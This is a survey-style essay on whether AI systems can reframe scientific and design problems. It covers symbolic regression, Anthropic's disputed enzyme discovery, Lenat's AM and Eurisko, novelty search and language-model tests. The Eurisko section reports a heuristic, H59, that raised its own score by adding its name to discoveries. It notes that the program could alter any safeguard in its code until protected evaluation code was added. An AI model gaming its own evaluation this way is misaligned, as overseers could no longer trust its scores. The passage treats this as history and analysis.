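Other programs look for the law itself. *Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula that fits a table of data, such as the average distances of three planets from the Sun and the lengths of their years.

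| Planet | Distance a (Earth = 1) | Year T (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 |

Given a table of each planet's orbital period T, in years, and its distance a from the Sun, in Earth–Sun distances, a program that tries simple formulas in turn will soon reach T = a^1.5, which is Kepler's third law. The formula fails if the table also includes planets of other stars, because the full law is T = √(a³/M), where M is the mass of the star compared with the Sun. No formula in a alone can fit, but the errors have a pattern. Around a star four times as heavy as the Sun, every planet's period is half as long as the formula predicts. A program allowed one unknown number per star can recover M from these errors, even though the table has no column for mass.

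AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, is a well-known system of this kind. It uses the units of the quantities to simplify a problem and trains a neural network on the data to look for structure. For example, if the network shows that only the difference between two quantities matters, the program replaces both with that difference, which leaves one fewer variable. It found all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, whereas earlier software had found 71. Djajadikerta objects that systems like this are given clean data and the right variables, and have so far rediscovered known equations.

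Related methods depend on similar choices. SINDy, from 2016, models how a system changes over time by selecting a few terms from a list the user supplies. PySR, the program Vafa and colleagues used to turn the network's predictions into formulas, searches only formulas built from operations the user allows. They allowed addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and reciprocals. Neither method can identify an important variable that someone has left out.

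Some systems recover unrecorded variables. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2023), Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and their large moons. They built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and gave each body one adjustable number. Symbolic regression then extracted the law of gravity from the trained network, and the adjustable numbers matched the bodies' masses. Training set the values of these numbers, but the researchers had already decided that every body has a single hidden property of this kind.

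In *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022), Boyuan Chen and colleagues built in less physics and started from video. One network learned to compress the current frames into a short list of numbers and predict the next frames from it. The program then estimated how many independent numbers the list needed, and a second network compressed it further. For a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, physicists use four variables (two angles and the speeds at which they change). The program estimated about 4.7. When the researchers tried to interpret its variables, two seemed to correspond loosely to the angles and the others remained unclear.

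The program changed the representation from millions of pixels to a handful of numbers, and it chose the numbers itself, but people had decided that it should look for a compact description. It can also find only variables that affect what the video shows, because others cannot help it predict the next frame. Cholera bacteria affected the death rates in Farr's tables, which differed between districts with different water, so a program might have inferred some hidden property of the water. Someone still had to examine the water to learn that this property was the presence of a living organism.

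### Language models that propose hypotheses

A language model can draw on far more than the columns of one table. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, starts with a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Some copies of Google's Gemini model then search the literature and propose hypotheses, while others criticise them. The system compares the hypotheses in pairs, gives each a chess-style rating, and sends the best back for revision. A language model judges which idea looks better, so Djajadikerta's worry about reviewers trained on existing science applies here.

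Laboratories have confirmed some of the system's proposals. Several existing drugs that it suggested for a type of leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in culture. In another test, researchers asked it why a family of genetic parasites occurs in so many species of bacteria. The parasites need parts from viruses to spread, and the hypothesis it ranked highest was that they pick up tails from many different viruses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had reached the same conclusion but had not published it. However, they had reported in 2023 that these parasites take tails from viruses, so an important part of the answer was already published.

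In both tests, people posed the question and the system answered it. A laboratory experiment can show that a hypothesis is true, but judging whether the hypothesis reframed the problem requires comparing it with the question the scientists asked. For example, a drug that works against leukaemia is a useful answer to a request for drugs, but it does not reframe the problem.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, doubt that language models can follow science at its earliest stage. They argue that new ideas take shape largely in conversation within small groups of specialists, whereas the models learn from written text. Harry Collins had earlier sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a radical critique of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but they all chose not to pursue it. Some of their reasons, such as never having heard of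 its author or journal, came from their knowledge of the field rather than from the text.

This argument is more about judging new ideas than having them. An outsider who lacks the specialists' sense of what to ignore will waste time on bad ideas, but may also take up a good one that they have dismissed. Collins and Thorne make an exception for fields they call "hypernormal", where researchers agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They expect machines to be useful there, and give molecular biology as an example.

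### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits it to agents running Claude, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

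The prompt was to find "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. One agent spotted a row of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats lay next to a gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein.

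In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own paper on the work, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why this might matter for methods as well as biology. The usual programs sort genes by features that researchers chose beforehand, so they miss anything unusual outside those features. A human expert can notice it by reading the sequences, but there are far too many to read. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and the records of its sessions confirm this.

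Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and found that the repeats produced small RNA molecules. Nobody has yet shown that the supposed enzyme is active or established what the system does. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the finding preliminary but said it might be a new mechanism for editing genes.

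Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group had known about the repeats for more than a year. None of this was published, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude while using it for his work. He wonders whether Anthropic trained later models on that material, although he admits he cannot be sure and that coincidences happen. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

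Mestre's records, which New York Times reporters reviewed, make it hard to maintain that nobody knew of the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about it. Without seeing the training data, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude found it independently. Even if Anthropic's denial is accurate, Claude could have learned of the system from a source other than private transcripts. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application in 2023 covering some of these enzymes, and such applications normally become public.

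Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests that Claude detected the pattern in the sequence it was given, but a model that had also read about the enzymes might show the same signals. A more decisive test would be to insert an invented arrangement of genes, which the agents could not have read about, into artificial DNA and see whether they report it.

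The agents did what the prompt asked rather than reframing the problem. They were asked to find interesting reverse transcriptases, and they found one with interesting repeats beside it. The repeats were unforeseen, but the word "interesting" was broad enough to include them.

Yet the agents were less confined than a model trained on Farr's tables. They wrote their own software and could look at the raw DNA when a list of features was not enough. By Anthropic's account, they also retrieved data from a 2022 experiment by another group, which showed that infected bacteria made large amounts of RNA from the repeats. Mestre's group had analysed the same experiment and told Claude about it, so this step too may not have been independent. Even so, an agent with such access can add new variables to its data, which Djajadikerta's argument assumes the system cannot do.

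### Narrower topics in AI-assisted research

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 41 million research papers, found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. Djajadikerta sees these findings as early signs of the problem he describes.

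To measure the range of topics, they used a language model to turn each paper into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects have similar numbers. They then compared how widely these numbers varied in samples of AI-assisted papers and of other papers. A lower figure means that the AI-assisted papers are closer together in subject.

Djajadikerta attributes the narrowing to AI attracting researchers to subjects with plenty of data, where existing theories are strong. If so, it comes from what scientists choose to study with AI, and would occur even if the systems could form new concepts. For example, a biologist narrows the field's coverage by moving from a rare fungus to human proteins because a good prediction tool exists for proteins.

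Spread is also a poor measure of reframing. Einstein's paper on relativity reframed the problem, but it would probably lie close to Lorentz's work on moving bodies on such a map because the two dealt with the same subject. A thousand routine papers on unrelated chemicals would cover a large area of the map without changing any question.

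## Programs that search over problem formulations

The agents that found the repeated DNA had the unusually loose objective of finding something interesting. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, had already written a program whose only objective was to find interesting mathematics. Later programs have searched over objectives, constraints and their own search rules. They come closer than a traffic controller to changing the problem they work on, though each has some part it cannot change.

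### AM and its interesting concepts

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) traces the idea to Lenat's disappointment with one of his earlier programs. Built from about a hundred cooperating "experts", it had reproduced a well-known piece of AI software perfectly but could do nothing else. Lenat decided that knowing the target in advance had made the task too easy. He chose elementary mathematics for his next program because a mathematician can play with ideas without a particular goal.

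In *AM*, Lenat (1976) presented the program AM, short for Automated Mathematician, as a form of heuristic search, meaning search guided by rules of thumb. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and several hundred heuristics. It used some heuristics to propose what to try next, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising one that had too few. It used others to score the results for usefulness and "interestingness" (Lenat and Brown, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*). AM added its discoveries to its vocabulary and could build on them.

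AM reached prime numbers in a few steps. It went from sets to the natural numbers, then to addition, then to multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and the inverse of multiplication splits a number into its divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with only two divisors. AM then reached a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

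Lenat's program AM was not given a specific problem to solve, and its search space grew as it ran. But after about 200 discoveries, it started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly in number theory. Adding some new heuristics by hand helped slightly.

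### Were the concepts already in the language?

AM stored each concept as a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that each of its members was also a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists. It then treated the new test as the definition of a concept worth exploring and looked for examples.

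AM is open to the criticism that the concepts it found were already implicit in LISP. LISP is closely tied to the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to a short mathematical program written in it often produces another piece of mathematics. On this view, AM found primes because they were a few edits away from where it started, and LISP's designers deserve much of the credit.

Lenat accepts most of this in *EURISKO*. He writes that AM was really exploring small LISP programs, which makes its success look more like a "fluke". He also attaches little significance to its discovery of arithmetic, because he had given it the idea of a bag, a collection that, unlike a set, can contain the same thing twice, such as the two threes in 3 + 3.

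Lenat and John Seely Brown still attributed AM's power to its heuristics, and its decline to its inability to discover new ones for the fields it opened up. Lenat added an explanation based on length. AM's first definitions took a couple of lines, and a random edit to two lines of LISP has a fair chance of meaning something. Later definitions ran to half a page, and the same kinds of edit mostly produced nonsense. He concluded that useful ideas must be short in whatever language a program searches. This is also the usual argument for searching over programs instead of graphs.

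Both explanations fit what AM did. An experiment could have separated them, for example by keeping the LISP definitions and replacing the heuristics with random choices. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain AM's successes and failures. He called the program a success for its novel behaviour but a failure of method. Haase (1987) observes in *Discovery Systems* that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

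### Eurisko and rules that rewrite rules

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts, so that one heuristic could modify another. At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, some more than a page long, and blind edits broke them. Over six years Lenat split these parts into dozens of small labelled fields, or slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko's edits then began to produce useful rules.

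Lenat made this change of representation, but Eurisko later made smaller ones of the same kind. When it was designing computer chips, the slot that listed a device's parts became overloaded. One of Lenat's rules recommended splitting any slot with three times the usual number of entries, and Eurisko replaced the list with separate ones for gates, wires and regions of the chip. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics.

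Eurisko could also learn from a bad revision. In one run, a heuristic generalised another heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The altered version registered as relevant much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, one of which, a ban on replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

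Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. Players in the national tournament had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of up to 100 ships. A single ship had about 50 features, many with ten or more possible settings, so it was impossible to try every fleet. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000, and they took 1,300 hours of computing.

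Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament. It had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, while most opponents had about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of its opponent's, which left Eurisko with 81 ships against about 15. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny ship that practically nothing could hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side.

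Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited the rulebook. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough to run the ship. Lenat readily describes such discoveries as loopholes with little relevance to real navies. All the fleets were legal but unforeseen options. Whether they were also specification gaming depends on whose goal is taken as the intended one. Lenat wanted to win, whereas the organisers presumably wanted plausible fleets. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of very fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

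The second victory is better evidence of learning than the first. Many of the 1981 designs had become illegal or useless, but Eurisko still had a heuristic for going close to an extreme without quite reaching it. It used this rule to design a ship with almost no defences, which played a key role in the 1982 final. But Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing rules he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked. He divided the credit 60/40 in his own favour and said that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone.

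### The rule that claimed credit

Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, based on how useful it had been. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture. Lenat found this out only when he watched H59 run.

This was specification gaming inside a program that could edit its own rules, and Lenat found it hard to prevent. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could have altered any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not change it. Eurisko could still revise its concepts, heuristics and slots, but no longer had complete control over how it evaluated them.

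The simulator was a second limit. Lenat notes that a discovery program can only reformulate the knowledge people put into its simulator. With a simulator built on Newton's physics, the program might arrive at Newton's laws or Lagrange's equivalent version of them, but not Einstein's.

### Novelty search

Eurisko's rules competed for a score, and H59 shows how a score can mislead. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a search that drops the score for progress altogether. In *novelty search*, as Kazakçı describes it, an evolutionary algorithm favours the candidates that differ most from those it already has. A common way to measure the novelty of a candidate x is

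ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours seen so far and dist measures how much two behaviours differ.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes, where an objective can be a bad guide. Suppose the exit is 10 metres from the start in a straight line. One corridor runs towards it but stops at a wall 1 metre short. The route that reaches the exit first leads away from it, to a point 15 metres from it, and then curves back.

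If the search scores robots by their final distance from the exit, a robot at the end of the blind corridor scores 1 metre. A robot that has learned the first half of the real route scores 15 metres, so selection discards it and the search keeps refining robots that drive into the wall. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for ending in the blind corridor after a few have stopped there, because that endpoint is no longer new. A robot that stops 15 metres from the exit survives if no other robot has been there, and its descendants can go further.

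The objective is misleading because it measures straight-line distance and ignores the maze's walls. A score based on the length of the remaining route would work, but calculating it requires a map, which would make the search unnecessary. Novelty search avoids this problem without giving the robots any information about the maze.

This kind of search has its own difficulties in large spaces. If a maze measures 10 metres by 10 metres and positions half a metre apart count as different places, a robot can stop in at most 400 places. A search that fills them all will eventually reach the exit. If the search instead compares the robots' positions at five moments, there are up to 400⁵, or about 10¹³, combinations, and most of them are aimless wandering.

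Someone also has to decide what counts as different. Final position is a good choice for a maze because the exit is a position. A designer who compared the robots' motor speeds would get robots that twitch in many different ways. The designer therefore uses knowledge of the intended problem to choose the measure of difference. Novelty search does not use the objective to select robots, but a person or program still has to notice when one reaches the exit.

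### Rewriting a constraint model

More recent work usually keeps a definite goal and searches for a better way to state it. *Towards Exploratory Reformulation of Constraint Models* (Miguel, Salamon and Stone, 2023) describes a planned system that does this for scheduling and similar problems. Solvers for these problems take a list of unknowns and the constraints on them. The same problem can be written in many ways, and it is hard to tell beforehand which version a solver will handle fastest.

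Their example is a party at a yacht club. Some boats act as hosts, and the crews of the others visit them over several rounds. No boat may exceed its capacity, no two crews may meet twice, and the organiser wants as few host boats as possible. The first formulation describes each round as a function that assigns a host to every boat. Since hosts stay on their own boats, each round also divides the boats into groups with one host in each. A reformulation can therefore use groups instead of functions.

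Another rewriting adds a constraint that the first version only implied. If no host boat is over capacity, the total number of people cannot exceed the hosts' combined capacity. Suppose there are 100 people and the largest boat holds 12. Eight boats hold at most 96, so there must be at least nine hosts. A solver with the added constraint can reject fewer than nine hosts before it schedules any visits. This counting argument is like the one for the chessboard, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

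Miguel and colleagues want a program to find sequences of such rewritings. It would test each new formulation on sample problems and continue searching from those that solvers handled well. The search would take a lot of computation, but organisers of later parties could reuse the result. The program could change only the representation, and its score would be the solver's performance.

The paper is a plan and reports no measured gain. The one rewriting rule it shows in detail swaps the two sides of an operation such as addition. Miguel and colleagues suggest that related rules could also create new kinds of problem. The solver's speed would then no longer be a safe score, because a rule could improve it by dropping constraints.

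### Choosing what to want from an alloy

Engineers often find out what they want only after seeing what is possible. *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* (Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project by some of the same team to develop an alloy for use above 2,000°C. The experts changed the problem with each batch of experiments. In the second batch, they added requirements for ductility, the ability to deform without breaking. In the third, they lowered the required strength from 50 to 40 megapascals because they cared more about ductility. Later, they combined several properties into one objective and allowed a new element, rhenium.

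The 2025 method lets a program make some of these choices. The program looks for an alloy of five metals that could be used in turbine blades, considering four properties: ductility, strength, density and the range of temperatures over which the alloy solidifies. Each problem formulation is a list of four coefficients, which act roughly like weights on the properties. The program picks a formulation, finds the alloy that solves it and receives a score for that alloy.

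The program chooses the next formulation by *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for searches in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation. A statistical model predicts the score of each untried formulation and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries the formulation with the largest expected improvement. The predictions rest on the assumption that similar problems have similar scores, where the distance between two problems is the sum of the differences between their coefficients.

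Khatamsaz and colleagues intend experts to supply the score by choosing between pairs of alloys. For the demonstration they replaced the experts with a fixed formula,

U = 1.5·u(ductility) + 1.3·u(strength) + u(density) + u(solidification range)

where each u converts a property into a value. Strength, for example, earns 99% of its possible value at 200 megapascals and almost nothing more beyond that. The program started with 40 known alloys and solved 40 further problems in each of 30 simulated runs. Scores rose quickly in the first few rounds. The best alloy had a strength of 206.6 megapascals, just past the point where more strength stops paying.

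The result does not show that searching over formulations was useful. The formula scores alloys directly, and the researchers had already calculated the properties of alloys across the whole space in steps of 5%. That makes about 10,600 compositions, few enough for a program to score them all and take the best. Khatamsaz and colleagues acknowledge that a precise formulation becomes unnecessary when experts score the alloys directly. The method would be more valuable if the experts changed their minds during a project, because the program could keep what it had learned from earlier problems, but the demonstration held their preferences fixed.

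### Evolving an objective for antennas

*Search Hardness-Aware LLM-Based Problem Formulation for Expensive Simulation-Driven Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a language model rewrite both the objective and the constraints. It applies the method mainly to antennas, where testing one design takes a slow physical simulation. The requirements, written in ordinary language, state the frequencies at which the antenna must respond strongly and those at which it must not. An engineer can turn them into an objective in many ways, for example by adding up all the violations or minimising the worst one. Even when two objectives count the same antennas as acceptable, an optimiser can search very differently under each.

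The method begins with 100 simulated designs spread across the search space. A language model judges which requirements each design meets. The program then picks out a pattern of successes that is both rare and promising, using the score

h(z) = (designs with pattern z) / (designs that pattern z beats)

where one pattern beats another if it meets all the same requirements and at least one more. The program considers only patterns that no other observed pattern beats, and it takes the one with the lowest h.

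Suppose there are three requirements, A, B and C. Fifty designs meet none of them, 30 meet only A, 13 meet only B, five meet A and B, and two meet A and C. The pattern A and B beats 93 designs, so its h is 5/93, or 0.054. The pattern A and C beats 80, so its h is 2/80, or 0.025. The program chooses A and C because its h is lower. The idea is that an optimiser will reach the common patterns without help, while C is hard to meet and should get priority.

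Next, a language model writes formulations as short programs, and another step checks them against the requirements and repairs them. A formulation scores well if it ranks the two chosen designs above the other 98. The language model combines or alters the best ones to produce new formulations, for up to 25 generations. The search needs no new simulations. An ordinary optimiser then uses the winning formulation and has 200 simulations left to run.

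Li and colleagues compared the results with those from two formulations by human experts and two that a language model wrote directly. Neither expert formulation led to an acceptable antenna in any of the five tasks. The table shows how many further simulations the other methods needed.

| Antenna task | Best formulation written directly by a language model | Full method | Full method, but with a pattern chosen at random |
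|---|---|---|---|
| HAE | 71 | 66 | 102 |
| CSL | 36 | 10 | 12 |
| HSL | Failed | 85 | 92 |
| HSE | Failed | 63 | Failed |
| WHG | Failed | 90 | Failed |

The gain is large on the three tasks where both the expert formulations and the directly written ones failed. The table has only one figure per task, so a small difference, such as 66 against 71, may be due to chance. Two expert formulations are also a small sample of what experts might write. The last column suggests that choosing a rare and promising pattern helped, especially on the two hardest tasks.

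However, a perfect score did not guarantee a fast search. On the HSE task, Li and colleagues repeated the process with five language models, and all five reached the maximum score. Yet the formulations from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed more than 100 simulations, far more than the 63 in the table. The score is easier to compute than search speed, which it stands in for, but it does not distinguish between the top-scoring formulations.

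The repair step mattered most. Without it, the method failed on all five antennas because the formulations ran without errors but left out requirements or pushed the design in the wrong direction. The method relies on a language model's reading of the requirements to judge whether a formulation matches what the engineers meant, since ranking two designs above 98 others does not show this.

### No signal for the intended problem

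*Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (Astorga, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a formulation's correctness as one of three core challenges in automatically turning descriptions into mathematics. A solver's output can show whether it solved a formulation and how long it took, but not whether the formulation captures the intended problem. Suppose a bakery must make at least 100 loaves as cheaply as possible, and the program writes "at most 100" by mistake. The solver will correctly report that the optimal plan is to make no loaves, which costs nothing.

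Their own system builds a formulation in four stages: the unknowns, the objective, the equations and the inequalities. At each stage, a language model proposes several versions, and a logic program removes those that differ only in wording. The language model then ranks the rest, and estimates whether each finished formulation is better than a reference version. On a set of 100 industrial problems, these estimates correlated at 0.48 with whether the formulation was correct. The correlation was 0.23 when the model scored each formulation separately.

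The same experiment shows the difference between producing a good formulation and recognising it. The first formulation was correct for 35 of the 100 problems. When the system could produce up to 16, at least one was correct for 48. For the additional 13 problems, the system had produced a correct formulation, but someone still had to pick it out. The underlying language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably be better at both producing and recognising correct formulations.

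For these figures, Astorga and colleagues counted a formulation as correct if solving it gave the known best value, which is only a proxy for correctness. A human expert who checked a sample agreed with this test 82% of the time. In two cases, the expert judged a formulation wrong even though it gave the best value. The test cannot be used outside a benchmark, because nobody knows the best value in advance.

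### The regress of criteria

Each of these systems has a fixed criterion one level above the thing it can change. AM kept its standards of interest fixed, Eurisko kept its protected code fixed, and novelty search does the same with its measure of difference. The later systems use a solver's performance, a formula for utility or a list of requirements as the fixed criterion. A designer could let a system revise that criterion too, but the system would need a further criterion to judge the revisions, so the top level stays fixed however many levels the designer adds.

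Kazakçı objects to ordinary search on similar grounds. He compares it to a computer-controlled machine carving a statue. The program may find a new sequence of cuts, but someone chose the statue before the search began. He proposes a system that would invent new kinds of object as well as ways to make them. It might, for example, keep designing mazes unlike any before and look for a way out of each. He suggests novelty search as one source of new designs, but concedes that the system would run out of combinations unless it could take in new elements from its surroundings. He thinks the central problem is deciding which novelties are worth pursuing. The system would need a standard for this, so his proposal moves the regress up a level without ending it.

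Reframing requires only that one formulation replace another and make different solutions reachable. Parts of the system can stay fixed, so the regress does not defeat the claim that it reframes. Li and colleagues' method reframes the problem for the optimiser, which receives a new objective and new constraints. For the method as a whole, the written requirements are the objective, and the new formulation is a different way of describing how to meet them. Whether the objective changed depends on which part of the system is meant, so any claim about this should specify the part.

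People are partly in the same position. The metallurgists who lowered the required strength also judged the new problem by a standard, presumably whether it would lead to an alloy that engineers could use. If having a fixed background standard ruled out reframing, then the metallurgists didn't reframe their problem either.

The metallurgists, however, had no overriding formula for setting their requirements. They asked for less strength because they saw that strong alloys were brittle, and other results might have led them to ask for less ductility instead. No aim always took priority over the others. A utility function fitted to their choices afterwards would not explain how they made them, although such a function can always be found.

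The outside world also corrects people's standards. An alloy can crack even if its designer hoped it would hold, and colleagues object when someone takes credit for their work. Nothing corrected H59 in this way until Lenat intervened. A program that could rewrite every standard by which it judged itself could not tell a better formulation from one that only made its results look better. Some criterion that the program cannot alter is therefore useful, though it need not stay the same forever.

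Choosing that criterion involves a trade-off. A solver's speed is easy to measure, but it is a safe score only while the question stays the same. Scoring by interest puts almost no limit on which problems the program can pursue, and fewer than one in ten of AM's later concepts were any good. The pairwise choices that Khatamsaz and colleagues plan to collect from experts fall somewhere in between. The experts could change their minds as results came in, and the program would then switch to a different problem, but the reasons for the change would come from the experts.

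## Tests of whether language models change how they represent a problem

Khatamsaz and colleagues gave their program an explicit mechanism for changing its problem formulation. A language model has no such mechanism, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it has changed how it represents a problem. Many of their tests come from the psychology of human problem solving.

### Getting stuck in a habit

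In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people 11 problems that involved measuring water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 litres and a target of 100 litres, for example, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 litres once and 3 litres twice. The same routine works for jars of 23, 49 and 3 litres and a target of 20, but it is easier to fill the 23-litre jar and pour off 3. People who had practised the long routine often kept using it. Psychologists call this a *mental set*. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) explains that they measure it by comparing how often people use the long method and the short one.

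*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models for this effect, using arithmetic problems from an earlier study of people. Six of the problems had a shortcut, as in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the 7s cancel, leaving 5 + 9. Another six, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, had no such shortcut. The researchers varied which kind came first. A model with a mental set should miss the shortcut more often when the problems without one come first.

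The order of the problems did not affect the number of steps in correct solutions, which took three steps when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and one when they did not. Haq and colleagues interpret the longer working as a mental set brought on by the request. But a model told to write out its steps will naturally write several, so the extra steps are poor evidence of a habit carried over from earlier problems.

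The accuracy figures are no more informative, because the answer key printed in the paper is wrong for three of the 12 problems. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, it gives 15 instead of 19. If the researchers scored the models against this key, a model that solved every problem correctly would score at most four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the long ones. The best scores they report match these limits, at 0.66 and 0.83. GPT-4o may therefore have solved every problem, and its lower score on the shortcut problems may come from errors in the key.

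Japanese children's riddles, or *nazonazo*, test a different habit, reading a word in its ordinary sense. A familiar one is "Which *pan* can nobody eat?" *Pan* means bread, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 201 such riddles to 38 language models that were released between 2023 and 2025 and had no web access during the test. They also gave 126 people 20 riddles each from a set of 120.

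On those 120 riddles, people averaged 52.9%, models trained to reason at length averaged 17.6%, and the other models averaged 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored within the margin of error of the human average. People's scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20, so few were close to that average. A perfect score may also reflect a good memory, since Japanese people know such riddles from childhood.

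Mizumoto and colleagues also found that models sometimes reached the right answer and then dropped it. When they searched the written reasoning from runs that ended in a wrong answer, they found the correct one in 5% of these runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% for Claude Opus 4, 31% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39% for Grok 4. They regard these figures as minimums because the search missed correct answers that were worded differently. But the search could also have counted words that a model mentioned without proposing them as the answer. If even half of these cases are genuine, a test that scores only final answers will miss some successful changes of representation.

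Newer models still find a related puzzle difficult. A remote associates test gives several words, such as "fountain", "baking" and "pop", and asks for another word that goes with all of them (here, "soda"). *CREATE* (2026) replaces the words with pictures. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5% of 80 puzzles and was the only model to beat the human average when given no worked examples. Models often answered with what the pictures literally showed. When given the cue words as text, they solved 53% of the puzzles, and the best solved 90%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in getting from a picture to the right sense of a word, a step the researchers did for the models by supplying the text.

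### Changing course in mid-reasoning

A reasoning model sometimes interrupts its own working with a phrase such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate", which looks like a person seeing a problem afresh. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these moments help in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals during training, they collected the models' written solutions to competition mathematics problems, and for the smallest model also to cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. They collected more than a million solutions in total.

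A program picked out solutions containing cue phrases, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had really changed its strategy. Its judgements agreed well with those of human readers. By this measure, 6.31% of solutions contained a shift in strategy. For the smallest model, 2.57% of solutions with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without one.

That comparison exaggerates the harm because it mixes three kinds of puzzle. Rush Hour accounts for about five in six of the shifted solutions, and the model almost never solved Rush Hour puzzles, with or without a shift. The results for each kind of puzzle are more informative.

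| Puzzle (smallest model) | Solutions with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

In mathematics, shifted solutions did much worse, partly because the model shifted more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared solutions to the same problem, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to about 8. The advantage in crosswords also shrank in this comparison, becoming too small to distinguish from chance.

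Even the adjusted gap does not show that changing course does harm. A model has more reason to reconsider when its first approach is failing, so shifts will be common in runs that were already going badly. Those runs could turn out worse because of the failing first approach rather than the shift.

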